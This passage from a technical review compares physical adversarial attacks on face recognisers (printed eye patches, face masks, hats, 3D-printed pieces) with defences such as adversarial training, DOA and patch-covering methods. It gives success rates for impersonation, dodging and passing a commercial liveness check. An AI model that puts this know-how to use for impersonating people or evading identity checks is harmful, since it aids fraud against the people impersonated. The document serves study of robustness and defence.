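4. The recogniser compares each drawing with a photograph of the target.

The test covers 200 faces from LFW and CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity pictures. Each head nods (pitch) and turns (yaw) by up to 15 degrees either way, and the light moves from one side to the other. A mixed test combines six pitch angles, six yaw angles and three lighting directions, for 108 pictures per face.

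Yang and colleagues call their attack Face3DAdv. It averages the loss over rendered views, but selects difficult views more often. The probability of selecting view *i* is

*P*ᵢ = exp(*J*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*J*ⱼ), summed over all views *j*

For impersonation, *J* is the squared distance to the target's feature vector, which equals 2 − 2 cos. Suppose the cosine similarity to the target is 0.5 from the front and 0 from below. The losses are then 1 and 2, so the program picks the view from below 73% of the time. PadvFace instead starts with the easy conditions. The choice seems to matter little, since favouring difficult views raised the success rate of CosFace patterns on ArcFace by only 1 to 1.4 percentage points.

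Rendering in 3D matters more. Patterns averaged over flat transformations fooled the model they were computed on in 99% of cases when the test rotated and skewed a flat picture, but in 60% of cases in the mixed 3D test on LFW. Face3DAdv reached 71% to 72% in the same 3D test.

### Patterns drawn by a face generator

Face3DAdv has two versions. One adjusts each pixel of the texture separately, and the other uses GenAP (generative adversarial patch), the method Xiao and colleagues used to make their face-like patches.

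GenAP uses a network trained on photographs of faces, which turns a list of numbers *s* into a picture *h*(*s*). The program keeps the attacker's photograph *x* outside the region mask *M* and fills the region from the generated face:

*x*\* = *x* · (1 − *M*) + *h*(*s*) · *M*

It then calculates how the similarity score depends on *s* and adjusts *s*, usually for 100 steps, without changing the generator. A step can thicken an eyebrow or change the colour of an eye, but it cannot set one pixel independently of the rest.

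With no bound on colour changes, a search over separate pixels could in principle find every pattern that GenAP can draw. Xiao and colleagues found two signs that the search settles on worse ones. On LFW, the success rate of impersonation patterns made on ArcFace and tested on CosFace rose from 31% to 42% when the search started from the target's face instead of the attacker's. Allowing larger colour changes improved transfer up to about 40 brightness steps and then reduced it, although a wider bound only adds patterns to choose from. The search was evidently fitting the pattern to peculiarities of the substitute model.

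The restriction can also be too tight. When the program could adjust only the generator's original random input, the patches fooled ArcFace itself in about 40% of attempts and CosFace in 12%. When it could adjust separate settings for each layer of the generator, the rates were 100% and 49%.

The next table gives impersonation rates for the two regions, from 400 pairs of LFW photographs. The separate-pixel search starts from the target's face.

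| Computed on → tested on | Eye region, separate pixels | Face mask, separate pixels | Eye region, GenAP | Face mask, GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace → CosFace | 42% | 37% | 50% | 47% |
| ArcFace → FaceNet | 24% | 15% | 40% | 28% |
| CosFace → ArcFace | 36% | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| CosFace → FaceNet | 32% | 18% | 46% | 29% |
| FaceNet → ArcFace | 17% | 23% | 25% | 15% |
| FaceNet → CosFace | 25% | 24% | 24% | 18% |

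With GenAP, the eye region leads in all six rows, though two of those leads are only about 3 points, which is within sampling error. With separate pixels, the face mask leads by 6 points when the attack is transferred from FaceNet to ArcFace. This reversal is probably real, because the mask also led by 7 points for the same transfer in Xiao and colleagues' tests on CelebA-HQ.

### Eye patch, face mask and hat

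In Yang and colleagues' simulator, patterns computed on CosFace and tested on ArcFace under mixed conditions gave impersonation rates of about 31% for an eye patch, 29% for a face mask and 9% for a hat. The eye patch rate is for LFW photographs and the face-like version of Face3DAdv. The other two rates come from a table with no label for the photographs or the version, so the three may not be comparable.

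| Object and data | Pitch | Yaw | Light | Mixed | Mixed, tested on FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye patch, LFW, face-like | 40% | 51% | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Eye patch, LFW, separate pixels | 23% | 29% | 31% | 15% | 28% |
| Eye patch, CelebA-HQ, face-like | 50% | 59% | 61% | 40% | 53% |
| Eye patch, CelebA-HQ, separate pixels | 29% | 38% | 41% | 22% | 32% |
| Face mask, unspecified | 36% | 48% | 49% | 29% | 27% |
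| Hat, unspecified | 11% | 12% | 12% | 9% | 10% |

On ArcFace, whether the eye patch or the face mask ranks higher depends on the missing details. If the mask figures come from the face-like version, the eye patch leads by 2 points on LFW or 11 on CelebA-HQ. If they come from the separate-pixel version, the mask leads by 14 points on LFW or 7 on CelebA-HQ. Even if the figures were correctly matched, a 2-point gap would mean little, because each percentage depends on only 100 faces if the 200 faces divide evenly between the collections.

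The published mixed-condition rate for the face mask on CosFace itself, 67.31%, may also be a copying error, because it is identical to the rate for the face-like eye patch on CelebA-HQ.

The hat clearly ranks last on unknown models, whichever version and photographs are used. It still succeeded in 56% of mixed-condition pictures on CosFace, the model used to compute it, so its main weakness is transfer to other models. Yang and colleagues suggest that the hat region is too small a part of the face to benefit from the 3D simulation.

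Pose and light hardly change this order. The success rate of the LFW face-like eye patch falls from 54% when only the light changes to 31% under mixed conditions, and that of the face mask falls by about the same proportion, from 49% to 29%. When the target is ArcFace, nodding lowers the success rates of all three objects more than turning the head does.

The same conditions help dodging attacks. A simple pixel pattern on the eye patch, computed on CosFace, dodged ArcFace in 27% of pictures when only yaw varied and in 68% under mixed conditions. For the face-like Face3DAdv pattern, the rate rose from 86% to 95%. A tilted, badly lit face probably resembles every stored photograph less, including the wearer's own. The tables include no results for the same heads without a pattern, so they do not show how many of these faces the recogniser would have missed anyway.

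### Why some studies rank face masks first

*FACESEC* ranks face masks above eyeglass frames, while Xiao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues favour the eye region. The studies differ in goal, shape, optimisation method, threshold and target model.

The attacker's goal alone cannot explain why the rankings conflict. *FACESEC*'s ranking comes from dodging attacks and Face3DAdv's from impersonation attacks, but Xiao and colleagues tested both, and attacking the eye region generally worked better for each.

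Shape is a more likely reason, because *FACESEC* used a thin frame and the other two studies probably used a patch over the whole eye region. Shape made a large difference in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), which compares an eye region, an eye region with the nose, and a face mask on the same 400 pairs of CelebA-HQ photographs. For flat patterns computed on the ResNet50 model, adding the nose raised the rate of successful impersonation against ArcFace from 21% to 73%.

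But shape does not explain the whole conflict. *FACESEC*'s thin frames dodged the open-set FaceNet in 44% of attempts on average. Xiao and colleagues' pixel-level eye patches had similar success, at 36% when computed on CosFace and 52% when computed on ArcFace. The studies differ much more on face masks, which succeeded in 56% of attempts in *FACESEC* but only 12% and 13% in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

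Two differences in *FACESEC*, its coarse colour grid and its probably stricter threshold, could explain the gap between the masks. At a stricter threshold, covering the lower face may be enough to prevent a match, which favours the object with the larger area.

The optimisation method can have an effect of this size. When Xiao and colleagues switched from optimising separate pixels to GenAP, with the same mask region, substitute (ArcFace), target and threshold, the success rate for dodging FaceNet rose from 13% to 73%. This increase is larger than any gap between the eye region and the face mask in their tests.

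The 2023 paper on 3D meshes also finds that the method can reverse the ranking. Its attack, AT3D, designs a raised, coloured piece to be 3D-printed and stuck to the face. A statistical model of human faces gives the piece's shape and colour by adding weighted variations to an average face, so the program searches 224 weights instead of thousands of separate surface points. The table compares AT3D with flat pixel patterns averaged over transformations. All the patterns were made for impersonation, with ResNet50 as the substitute model.

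| Method | ArcFace, eye region | ArcFace, face mask | MobileFace, eye region | MobileFace, face mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pixels | 21% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| AT3D | 60% | 46% | 75% | 52% |

On ArcFace, the mask scores 14 points higher than the eye region with flat pixels, but 14 points lower with AT3D. On MobileFace, the eye region scores higher in both cases.

The exceptions in which masks do better tend to have ArcFace as the target. With both flat methods in the AT3D tests, the mask beat the eye region only when ArcFace was the target. Xiao and colleagues' reversals also occurred when patterns computed on FaceNet were tested on ArcFace. In *FACESEC*, masks' lead over frames was about three times as large on the open-set ArcFace models as on FaceNet. Where the eye region does better in the GenAP tests, its lead with patterns computed on CosFace is still smaller on ArcFace (3 points)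 than on FaceNet (17 points).

ArcFace may therefore depend more on the lower face than FaceNet does. If so, a study with mostly ArcFace targets is more likely to rank masks first, whatever objects it compares. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models called ArcFace differ across studies and the Xiao et al. and Face3DAdv papers share some authors.

### From rendered heads to people

Yang and colleagues checked their simulator with five volunteers, each of whom tried to impersonate one person from LFW. The volunteers wore 3D-printed eye pieces and repeated the poses and lighting changes in front of a camera, with CosFace as the target. The simulated rates below are for patterns computed on CosFace itself, the setting most likely to match the trial.

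| Pattern | Pitch | Yaw | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAP, simulated | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| GenAP, worn | 42% | 54% | 58% |
| Face3DAdv, simulated | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| Face3DAdv, worn | 65% | 69% | 72% |

The simulation correctly predicted the order of the two methods and of the three conditions, but it overstated success by 23 to 41 points. Yang and colleagues' claim that it approximates physical performance well is therefore fair only for the order, and even the order is uncertain because a single volunteer's result accounts for 20 points. The physical trial tested only the eye region, which they chose because it had transferred best in simulation, so the trial cannot confirm that this region transfers better than masks and hats.

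The gap was larger in the 2026 face-paint trials by Borsukiewicz and colleagues. They described each pattern by its width, angle and colours, and adjusted these values by gradient descent. During the search, they simply blended the pattern into the photograph at 40% opacity.

Redrawing the pattern more realistically with the image generator made little difference to the estimate of how well it works on a painted face. On the four models used in the search, average accuracy against the strongest pattern was 0.29 with the flat overlay and 0.30 on the generated images, but 0.76 on painted people. Both kinds of image therefore overstated the pattern's effect.

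Borsukiewicz and colleagues took 1,120 photographs of their volunteers, in five poses and at two distances. Before applying paint, they set each model's threshold on that day's photographs of the same people. The simulation used thresholds from LFW, so the different thresholds may explain part of the gap. The paint moved similarity scores towards the threshold, but often not past it.

The ranking of the models changed more between generated images and painted faces than the ranking of the patterns did. The two convolutional networks that did better than the transformers on painted faces identified only 17% and 12% of the generated images with the same pattern. An operator who relies on simulation can therefore identify a strong pattern but still buy the wrong recogniser.

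The camera's position also matters. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) studied patches on objects instead of faces. They rebuilt real scenes in 3D from photographs taken from many angles, placed a fixed patch in each scene and rendered it from new positions. The success rates had 99.30% agreement with those from physical photographs, compared with 93.54% for a patch warped as a flat picture. The flat method was least accurate at close, slanted views, where it could predict high success for patches that almost never worked. These results are a reason to report the angles and distances at which a face patch works, alongside its average success rate.

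### Liveness checks and infrared light

A payment terminal or border gate may check for a live, uncovered face before it compares identities. This check is called presentation attack detection, and a presentation attack is anything shown to the camera to interfere with the system. Detectors look for traces such as the interference patterns of a screen, or use depth and infrared sensors. These sensors can detect a flat printed patch even if its colours are right, because it lacks the relief of a face and may reflect infrared light differently from skin.

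Most attack studies do not test against liveness defences. A table in Yang's AT3D paper lists seven earlier physical methods, including printed frames, hats, stickers and face masks, and only Face3DAdv had been tested against a commercial liveness defence. GenAP's eye pieces passed that defence in 5.11% of cases and Face3DAdv's in 85.52%.

A liveness check can greatly widen the gap between two attacks. Under varying light, the recogniser accepted the wearer as the target in 58% of cases with GenAP patterns and 72% with Face3DAdv patterns. If passing the liveness check is independent of fooling the recogniser, the rates for doing both are about 3% and 62%.

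Yang and colleagues attribute the high pass rate to the 3D-printed piece, which hardly changes the depth of the face. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they sent the service pictures, and it could at most estimate depth from those. They also tested only the eye region, so it is unknown how liveness checks affect the ranking of eye patches, masks and hats. Liveness checks protect less against dodging, because a person they reject is still unidentified, although the rejection may alert a guard.

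Detectors are weaker against attacks absent from their training. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) describe tests with faces printed on 100 T-shirts. Two recognisers accepted about 99% of the attacks when the wearer's own face was hidden. The best of five general detectors had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, which means it missed about one attack in eight when set to wrongly reject the same share of genuine users. Ibsen and colleagues separated all attacks from genuine users by checking whether the face was too low on the body, but that check would not catch a patch worn on the face.

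Most anti-recognition eyewear on sale in 2026 also relies on infrared light. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* describes sunglasses from Solir Optics that block infrared light and a lens coating from Zenni Optical that reflects it. Neither uses a pattern computed against a recogniser, and neither should have much effect on a visible-light camera. The designer Kerin Rose Gold instead sells frames with black-and-white patterns inspired by naval dazzle camouflage. PetaPixel gives no test results for any of these products, so they cannot be compared with the optimised eyeglass frames.

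## Defences that retrain the recogniser

Cut-out training leaves a network vulnerable to misleading patterns. Adversarial training addresses these by adding attacked photographs, labelled with the correct names, to the training set. The defence is contained in the network's weights, so recognition takes no longer than before. A white-box attacker knows those weights, so any white-box attack on such a network is also an adaptive attack, meaning one computed with knowledge of the defence.

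Adversarial training was the most robust of the defences that Yang and colleagues compared in *RobFR*, but it required long training and reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. They tested it only against whole-image noise, so its robustness may not extend to local perturbations.

### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the network weights *θ* with the lowest average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the most damage possible to each photograph:

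minimise over *θ*: average of [ maximum over *δ* of loss(*S*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ], with ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

Suppose weights A give an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered photographs and 3.0 on attacked ones, while weights B give 0.4 and 0.9. Ordinary training would select A, and adversarial training would select B even though its loss on unaltered photographs is higher.

Nobody can calculate the exact maximum for a large network, so the program approximates it with PGD. For each batch of photographs, the program runs the attack, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one. The network learns to resist only the kind of attack the program generates, within the bound *ε*.

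A large bound can stop the training from working. Wu and colleagues made no progress when they trained directly with a bound of 16 brightness steps. They got further with a curriculum that started at 4 steps and doubled the bound each round, with each round continuing from the previous classifier.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing changes how the system reaches its answer as well as how it is trained. With *f* as the underlying classifier and *η* as the random noise, the vote that defines the smoothed classifier *g* is:

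*g*(*x*) = the person *c* with the highest probability P(*f*(*x* + *η*) = *c*)

The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 1,000 noisy copies of each photograph and trained *f* on noisy images so that it could still recognise people in them. If *f* identifies 620 copies as Anna and 250 as Berta, the answer is Anna. A faint perturbation might switch 50 copies from Anna to Berta, but the answer would still be Anna.

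If the winner's true share of the votes, *p*, is above one half, the vote is mathematically guaranteed to give the same result after any change with a Euclidean size below *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For *σ* = 1, the largest value in Wu and colleagues' tests, and *p* = 0.99, this limit is about 2.3. A boldly patterned eyeglass frame can make a change of size 49 or more, so the guarantee does not cover it. The frame also appears in the same place in every noisy copy, so its effect does not average out.

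### Conventional defences against an eyeglass frame

Wu and colleagues tried both methods on a VGGFace classifier for ten people, with 470 test photographs. They ran an eyeglass-frame attack of up to 300 steps on each version, with full knowledge of the network.

None of the adversarially trained classifiers worked well once the attack had run for more than 20 steps. The best, trained on noise of up to 8 brightness levels, identified fewer than 70% of unaltered photographs and fewer than 40% under strong attacks. Curriculum training preserved more of the accuracy on unaltered photographs but protected less against eyeglass frames, even when the noise limit was raised to 32. Smoothed classifiers stayed below 20% accuracy even under fairly weak attacks and often dropped to nearly zero.

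Both methods did much better against the noise they were built for. The earlier result showed this for smoothing, and the next table gives the results for curriculum training against 20 steps of PGD over the whole image.

| Largest noise in training | No attack | Attack of up to 4 steps of brightness | Up to 8 | Up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 98.94% | 1.70% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 96.17% | 88.94% | 69.36% | 9.57% |
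| 16 | 90.64% | 83.83% | 73.62% | 35.96% |
| 32 | 80.85% | 74.04% | 63.82% | 43.62% |

Wu and colleagues considered whether the defence failed against frames because robust training is too hard for a network to achieve or because the training noise differs too much from a worn object. The table supports the second explanation, since the same networks did learn to resist noise. A network trained on small changes across the whole image learns little about resisting a large change to one part of it.

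Their tests with square patches support this more strongly. When a patch covered 5% of the image, the undefended classifier identified 81% of the photographs, while the four curriculum-trained classifiers identified only 43% to 52%. Noise training had made small patches more harmful, perhaps because a network that has learned to ignore faint detail relies more on bold shapes and colours, which a patch can supply.

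### Training on rectangles

Defense against occlusion attacks (DOA) trains the recogniser to minimise its maximum loss under attack, as noise training does, but replaces the whole-image noise with rectangles from the rectangular occlusion attack (ROA). The rectangles measure 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels, about 10% of the image. In Wu and colleagues' main tests, projected gradient descent (PGD) ran for 30 or 50 steps in each rectangle. Training took 5 passes through the photographs, compared with 30 for noise training.

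DOA hardly reduced accuracy on unperturbed images, which was 97.45% to 98.72% for the four versions trained with 50 PGD steps, compared with 98.94% for the undefended classifier. It did far better than noise training or smoothing against eyeglass frames. *FACESEC* reports the gain as 80%, presumably meaning percentage points. The rectangle's proportions made little difference as long as training used enough PGD steps.

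The table gives accuracy against the square patches. The DOA column shows the range over two rectangle shapes and two ways of searching for the rectangle's position.

| Patch area | Undefended | Curriculum noise training, up to 16 | Smoothing, *σ* = 1 | DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 48% | 62% | 98–99% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 36% | 96–98% |
| 15% | 19% | 29% | 34% | 87–97% |
| 20% | 10% | 24% | 25% | 57–92% |
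| 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% | 24–44% |

DOA still gives some protection against patches somewhat larger than those used in training. At 20%, twice the training area, the result depends heavily on the version, and at 25% every version fails on most photographs. These patches were also a fairly mild test. Wu and colleagues designed each pattern on 27 photographs to make the recogniser identify every face as one chosen person, then placed it at a random position and angle. A pattern fitted to a single photograph and placed where it is most effective should cause more errors.

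Training with rectangles also helped against other shapes. Wu and colleagues tested DOA against a group of triangles with a circle, one large triangle, and a heart covering 8% of the face, and it resisted all three well. DOA did not help against noise across the whole image. With noise of 8 brightness steps, none of the four versions tested identified anyone, and neither did the undefended classifier.

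### Five recognisers, three objects

Wu and colleagues had designed DOA for VGGFace and eyeglass frames. Tong and colleagues then applied DOA to all five closed-set systems in *FACESEC* and attacked the retrained systems with frames, stickers and face masks.

With DOA, face masks still succeeded in more than 70% of attempts on four of the five recognisers. One of the four was VGGFace, which identified more than 70% of photographs with adversarial frames or stickers, though without DOA these had dodged it almost every time. On FaceNet, DOA cut the dodging rate for face masks from 100% to 24% but gave considerably less protection against frames and stickers.

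The size of the perturbed area could explain the VGGFace result. A face mask covers about a quarter of the image before warping, and Wu and colleagues' DOA classifiers failed on 56% to 76% of photographs with square patches of that size. Stickers cover about 20%, and most of those classifiers still did reasonably well with patches that size. The colour grid may also matter. ROA sets every pixel separately, so a network trained on it might learn to ignore fine patterns but remain vulnerable to broad blocks of colour.

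Neither explanation fits FaceNet, which resisted the largest and coarsest object better than the smaller, finer ones. The difference is too large to be sampling error with 100 photographs, but chance in training may explain part of it. Wu and colleagues' four versions of DOA differed by up to 35 percentage points on the same 20% patches, and *FACESEC* gives one result for each retrained network and object. Training each network several times would show whether FaceNet's reversal is stable. Until then, good results with one object or network are weak evidence about any other.

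### Why a later test found almost no protection

Liu and colleagues compared *RADAP*, a defence that finds and covers patches, with rival methods including DOA in 2023. They trained DOA on the same MobileFaceNet system as in their occlusion tests. The table gives robust accuracy under their standard PGD attack.

| Attacked region | Undefended, dodging | DOA, dodging | DOA, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
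| Glasses | 0.00% | 3.15% | 29.21% |
| Stickers | 0.04% | 24.58% | 63.73% |
| Face mask | 0.00% | 1.20% | 16.35% |
| Random rectangles | 14.12% | 30.77% | 50.15% |
| Fourier shapes | 5.51% | 12.47% | 22.59% |

DOA also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 89.43% to 80.07%. The impersonation figures are higher because the attacker pushes each face towards one particular person, and the system sometimes still chooses the right name. Three other attacks, which Liu and colleagues consider stronger than PGD, did less damage to DOA in every region. Under those attacks, its dodging accuracy was 4% to 13% on glasses, 31% to 51% on stickers and 2% to 15% on face masks.

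The result for glasses is so far from the earlier ones that the set-ups need comparing.

| | Wu and colleagues | *FACESEC*, VGGFace | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | VGGFace | VGGFace | MobileFaceNet |
| People on the list | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 224 × 224 | 112 × 112 |
| Attack steps | Up to 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Largest colour change | Full range | Full range | 0.3 of the range |
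| Result of DOA against frames or glasses | Gain of about 80 points | More than 70% accuracy | 3.15% accuracy |

The limit on colour changes cannot explain the low accuracy, because Liu and colleagues set a lower limit than the other two studies. Their attack also used the fewest steps, but its 100 steps were probably enough, because it moved each colour value by 0.007 per step and any value could reach the limit in 43. Wu and colleagues' frame attack substantially changes only the most sensitive values at each step, so it may have been less thorough than its 300 steps make it seem.

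A longer list of people should make dodging easier because it gives an attacker more wrong answers to aim for. But the list's length is unlikely to be the main reason, since VGGFace also had 100 people in *FACESEC* and still resisted eyeglass frames.

Architecture is a more likely explanation. *FACESEC* shows that the same defence can produce very different results on different networks, and MobileFaceNet is unusually small. Yang and colleagues list 1.2 million weights for it and 43.8 million for their ArcFace model, and they found that larger networks usually resist attacks better. A small network may be unable to learn both the faces and the attacks. The 9-point loss on unaltered photographs fits this explanation, since Wu and colleagues' versions lost at most 1.5 points.

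Shape can be only part of the problem, because DOA reached just 31% accuracy on random rectangles, the shape closest to those used in its training. The training may therefore have been weak. Liu and colleagues describe their attack settings in detail but give no rectangle size, number of PGD steps or training length for DOA. Their glasses region may also be larger than a thin frame, since simply covering it lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 25 points. Retraining VGGFace and MobileFaceNet with identical rectangles, then attacking both in the same way, would show how much the choice of network matters.

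### Results on open-set systems

The original DOA was designed for classifiers that recognise a fixed list of people. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, adapted it for face verification, which compares two photographs. They used a modified VGGFace network and tested it on 27 people who had not appeared in training.

They also proposed an alternative that skips ROA's search for the best position and puts each training patch in a random place, but uses an image generator to make the comparison harder. Given photographs of Anna and Berta, the generator draws Anna with Berta's pose, hair and background. Adversarial patches cover part of Berta's real photograph, and the network has to tell it from the generated picture by facial features alone.

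The table gives the area under the ROC curve for impersonation attacks. This is the probability that a genuine pair scores better than an impostor pair, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The eyeglass frame covers 2.6% of the image and the small square 2.5%. The eye patch covers 10% and uses one pattern for many attackers.

| Training method | No attack | Eyeglass frame | Small square | Eye patch |
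|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches in random positions | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| DOA, 10 candidate positions | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| Random positions with generated faces | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

Searching for a damaging position clearly works better than random placement. The generated faces add only 0.01 to 0.03 to DOA's scores, a small gain for a test with 27 people. Training took 11 hours instead of 25, but the generator needed another 14 hours, so this saves time only if an operator reuses the generator.

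Both methods were poor at stopping dodging. At a false positive rate of 5%, DOA caught 19.8% of the attempts and the method with generated faces caught 25.2%. Resistance to impersonation is therefore weak evidence of resistance to dodging, at least for this kind of system.

*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) reports even weaker results for DOA on an open-set ArcFace model, with a patch covering 8% of the image. Four standard attacks dodged the undefended system in 98% to 100% of attempts and the DOA version in 67% to 96%. Impersonation succeeded in 89% to 100% of attempts without DOA and 90% to 97% with it. DOA also lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs from 88.86% to 79.55%.

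That comparison probably understates what DOA can do. The training attack ran for 10 steps of 2 brightness levels, so it could change a colour value by at most 20 levels, whereas Wu and colleagues' settings allowed changes large enough to turn mid-grey into black or white. A network trained on faintly altered rectangles is poorly prepared for a patch in full colour, so the result is better evidence about these training settings than about open-set systems.

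### Training defences since 2024

Nobody appears to have tested a training defence from 2025 or 2026 on eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks together. The newest one for face recognition, from *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), deals with edits that make a face look older, turn it slightly or change its lighting. The attack, BoundStyle, makes these edits by adjusting, within a set limit, the internal code from which an image generator redraws the photograph.

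StyleAT trains on three versions of each batch: unaltered photographs, edited ones, and edited ones with added pixel noise of up to 24 brightness levels. The noise is included because some editing attacks also introduce faint noise. To limit computation, StyleAT runs BoundStyle for only 3 steps during training, compared with 30 in the tests. Training one network still takes about four days on eight graphics processors.

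Shapira and colleagues compared StyleAT with DOA on 216 pairs of LFW photographs. They also used DiffPrivate, an editing attack that was not used to train StyleAT. The table shows the share of attacked pairs that a ResNet model still recognised as the same person.

| Attack and strength | Undefended | DOA | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 69.4% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 35.4% | 50.7% |
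| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 42.6% | 47.2% |

At BoundStyle's highest strength, DOA did 4 to 6 points worse than no defence on both networks and both photo collections in the study. Each gap is within sampling error, but all are in the same direction. DOA helped against DiffPrivate on LFW, which is surprising for a defence trained on rectangular occlusions. At the highest strengths of both attacks, people also found the edited faces much harder to match, so some of the errors reflect a real change in appearance.

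*Embodied Active Defense* leaves the ArcFace feature extractor unchanged and trains an additional network that turns the camera and combines up to four views of the face. The training patches contain random noise rather than optimised patterns. The four standard attacks succeeded in at most 14% of dodging attempts and at most 7% of impersonation attempts. An adaptive attack succeeded in 22% and 8%. These figures may be optimistic, because the adaptive attack only averaged over possible camera movements. Calculating through the whole sequence would have needed too much memory.

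Its successor, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), also keeps ArcFace's weights fixed, and it limits the camera's rotation so that the system cannot succeed just by turning the patch out of view. Both papers vary how the patch is computed, which is a different test from varying the object that carries it. Both defences need a camera that can move around the person, so they do not work on a single stored photograph.

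Certified training aims for a guarantee rather than good results against known attacks. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues describes a version for patches that uses interval bound propagation to calculate the range of values each part of the network could take under any permitted attack. If a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −0.2 and 1.2. Training then favours weights that give the right answer the highest score across the whole range. According to the survey, the protection extends to patches of other shapes. But the method comes from general image classification, and its guarantees for simple images may not be achievable for large face recognisers.

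A certified robustness guarantee covers only the changes it was calculated for. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes an attack that generates a complete face instead of perturbing a photograph. The attack exposed weaknesses in adversarially trained models from *RobFR* and in a face recogniser with certified protection against small perturbations.

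## Defences that find, cover or filter the perturbation

An operator who does not want to retrain a recogniser can first run another program that might compress the photograph, cover a suspicious area or reject the photograph. Each of these defences assumes something about the shape, size or texture of a perturbation, and an attacker can choose an object that does not fit the assumption. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that defences tend to work against particular kinds of attack and that none handles them all.

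### Filters for fine detail

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, writes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a set step. The steps are mostly larger for fine waves, because viewers hardly notice small changes in them. Suppose the step for one fine wave is 60 and a smooth piece of cheek contains none of that wave. Rounding then removes a perturbation that adds a strength of 20, but only reduces one that adds 200 to 180.

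JPEG compression as a defence relies on the perturbation being faint and fine-grained. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that compression often undid much of the damage from small whole-image perturbations, but not from larger ones. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit mainly to the loss of high-frequency content.

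Wearable objects are clearly visible, and the colour grid in *FACESEC* is coarse. Its cells are wider than a JPEG block before warping, so compression should leave them almost intact.

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) describes a filter that finds regions where changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels are large and concentrated, and damps the changes only in those regions before the picture reaches the recogniser. The "gradients" in the title are these changes in brightness, not gradients of the loss. The method relies on the perturbation being busier than the face around it, so a smooth pattern computed with a total-variation penalty could be left undamped.

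### PatchCleanser's two rounds of covering

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides the patch without trying to locate it. It tries plain rectangular covers all over the picture, spaced so that at least one hides the whole patch wherever it is.

1. In the first round, the program applies one cover at a time and records the classifier's answer. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
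2. If they disagree, it takes each cover that produced a minority answer, keeps it in place and adds every cover in turn as a second one. If the minority answer stays the same throughout, the program returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, the program returns the majority answer.

Suppose Anna wears a patch that makes the classifier identify her as Berta, and only one of nine covers hides it. The first round gives Berta eight times and Anna once. The program keeps the cover that produced Anna in place and adds a second cover in each position. The patch stays hidden, so every result should still be Anna, and the program returns Anna. If another cover had missed the patch and produced Clara, some second cover would have hidden the patch and produced Anna, and the program would have discarded Clara because the results disagreed.

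PatchCleanser assumes that one cover can hide the whole perturbation and that the subject remains recognisable behind two covers. A face mask makes both assumptions harder to satisfy because it is so large. A single cover can hide three stickers on the forehead and cheeks only if it hides most of the face.

### Segment and Complete

A defence can train a network to find the perturbation instead of trying many covers. *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) does this for object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. (A different Liu and colleagues developed RADAP.) Its segmenter gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch and marks those above 0.5. The segmenter trains first on pictures with square patches and then on patches computed to fool it.

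A completion step then fills gaps in the segmenter's output by comparing the marked pixels with every possible square of a few set sizes. If the marked pixels and a square differ on few enough pixels, the program covers the whole square. For a 50 × 50 patch, which has 2,500 pixels, a tolerance of 20% allows a difference of 500 pixels. If the segmenter misses 400 of the patch's pixels and wrongly marks 50 others, the difference is 450, so the program covers the full square. If the patch might not be square, the program covers the segmenter's marked pixels as well as any completed squares.

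On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the undefended detector scored 49.0 out of 100 on clean pictures and 14.4 with a 100 × 100 patch. The defence raised the score with the patch to 45.0. It also did well against rectangles, circles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses, but these all fit its assumption that a patch is solid and compact.

### RADAP's segmenter and its split-and-fill step

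RADAP is designed for faces and for patches with less regular shapes. Liu and colleagues trained its recogniser with Fourier cut-outs so that it can cope with covered areas. They trained its segmenter on adversarial patches with Fourier outlines that fill 2% to 30% of the picture. They ran PGD for 1 to 1,000 steps on each training patch, so the training data includes both weak and strong patterns.

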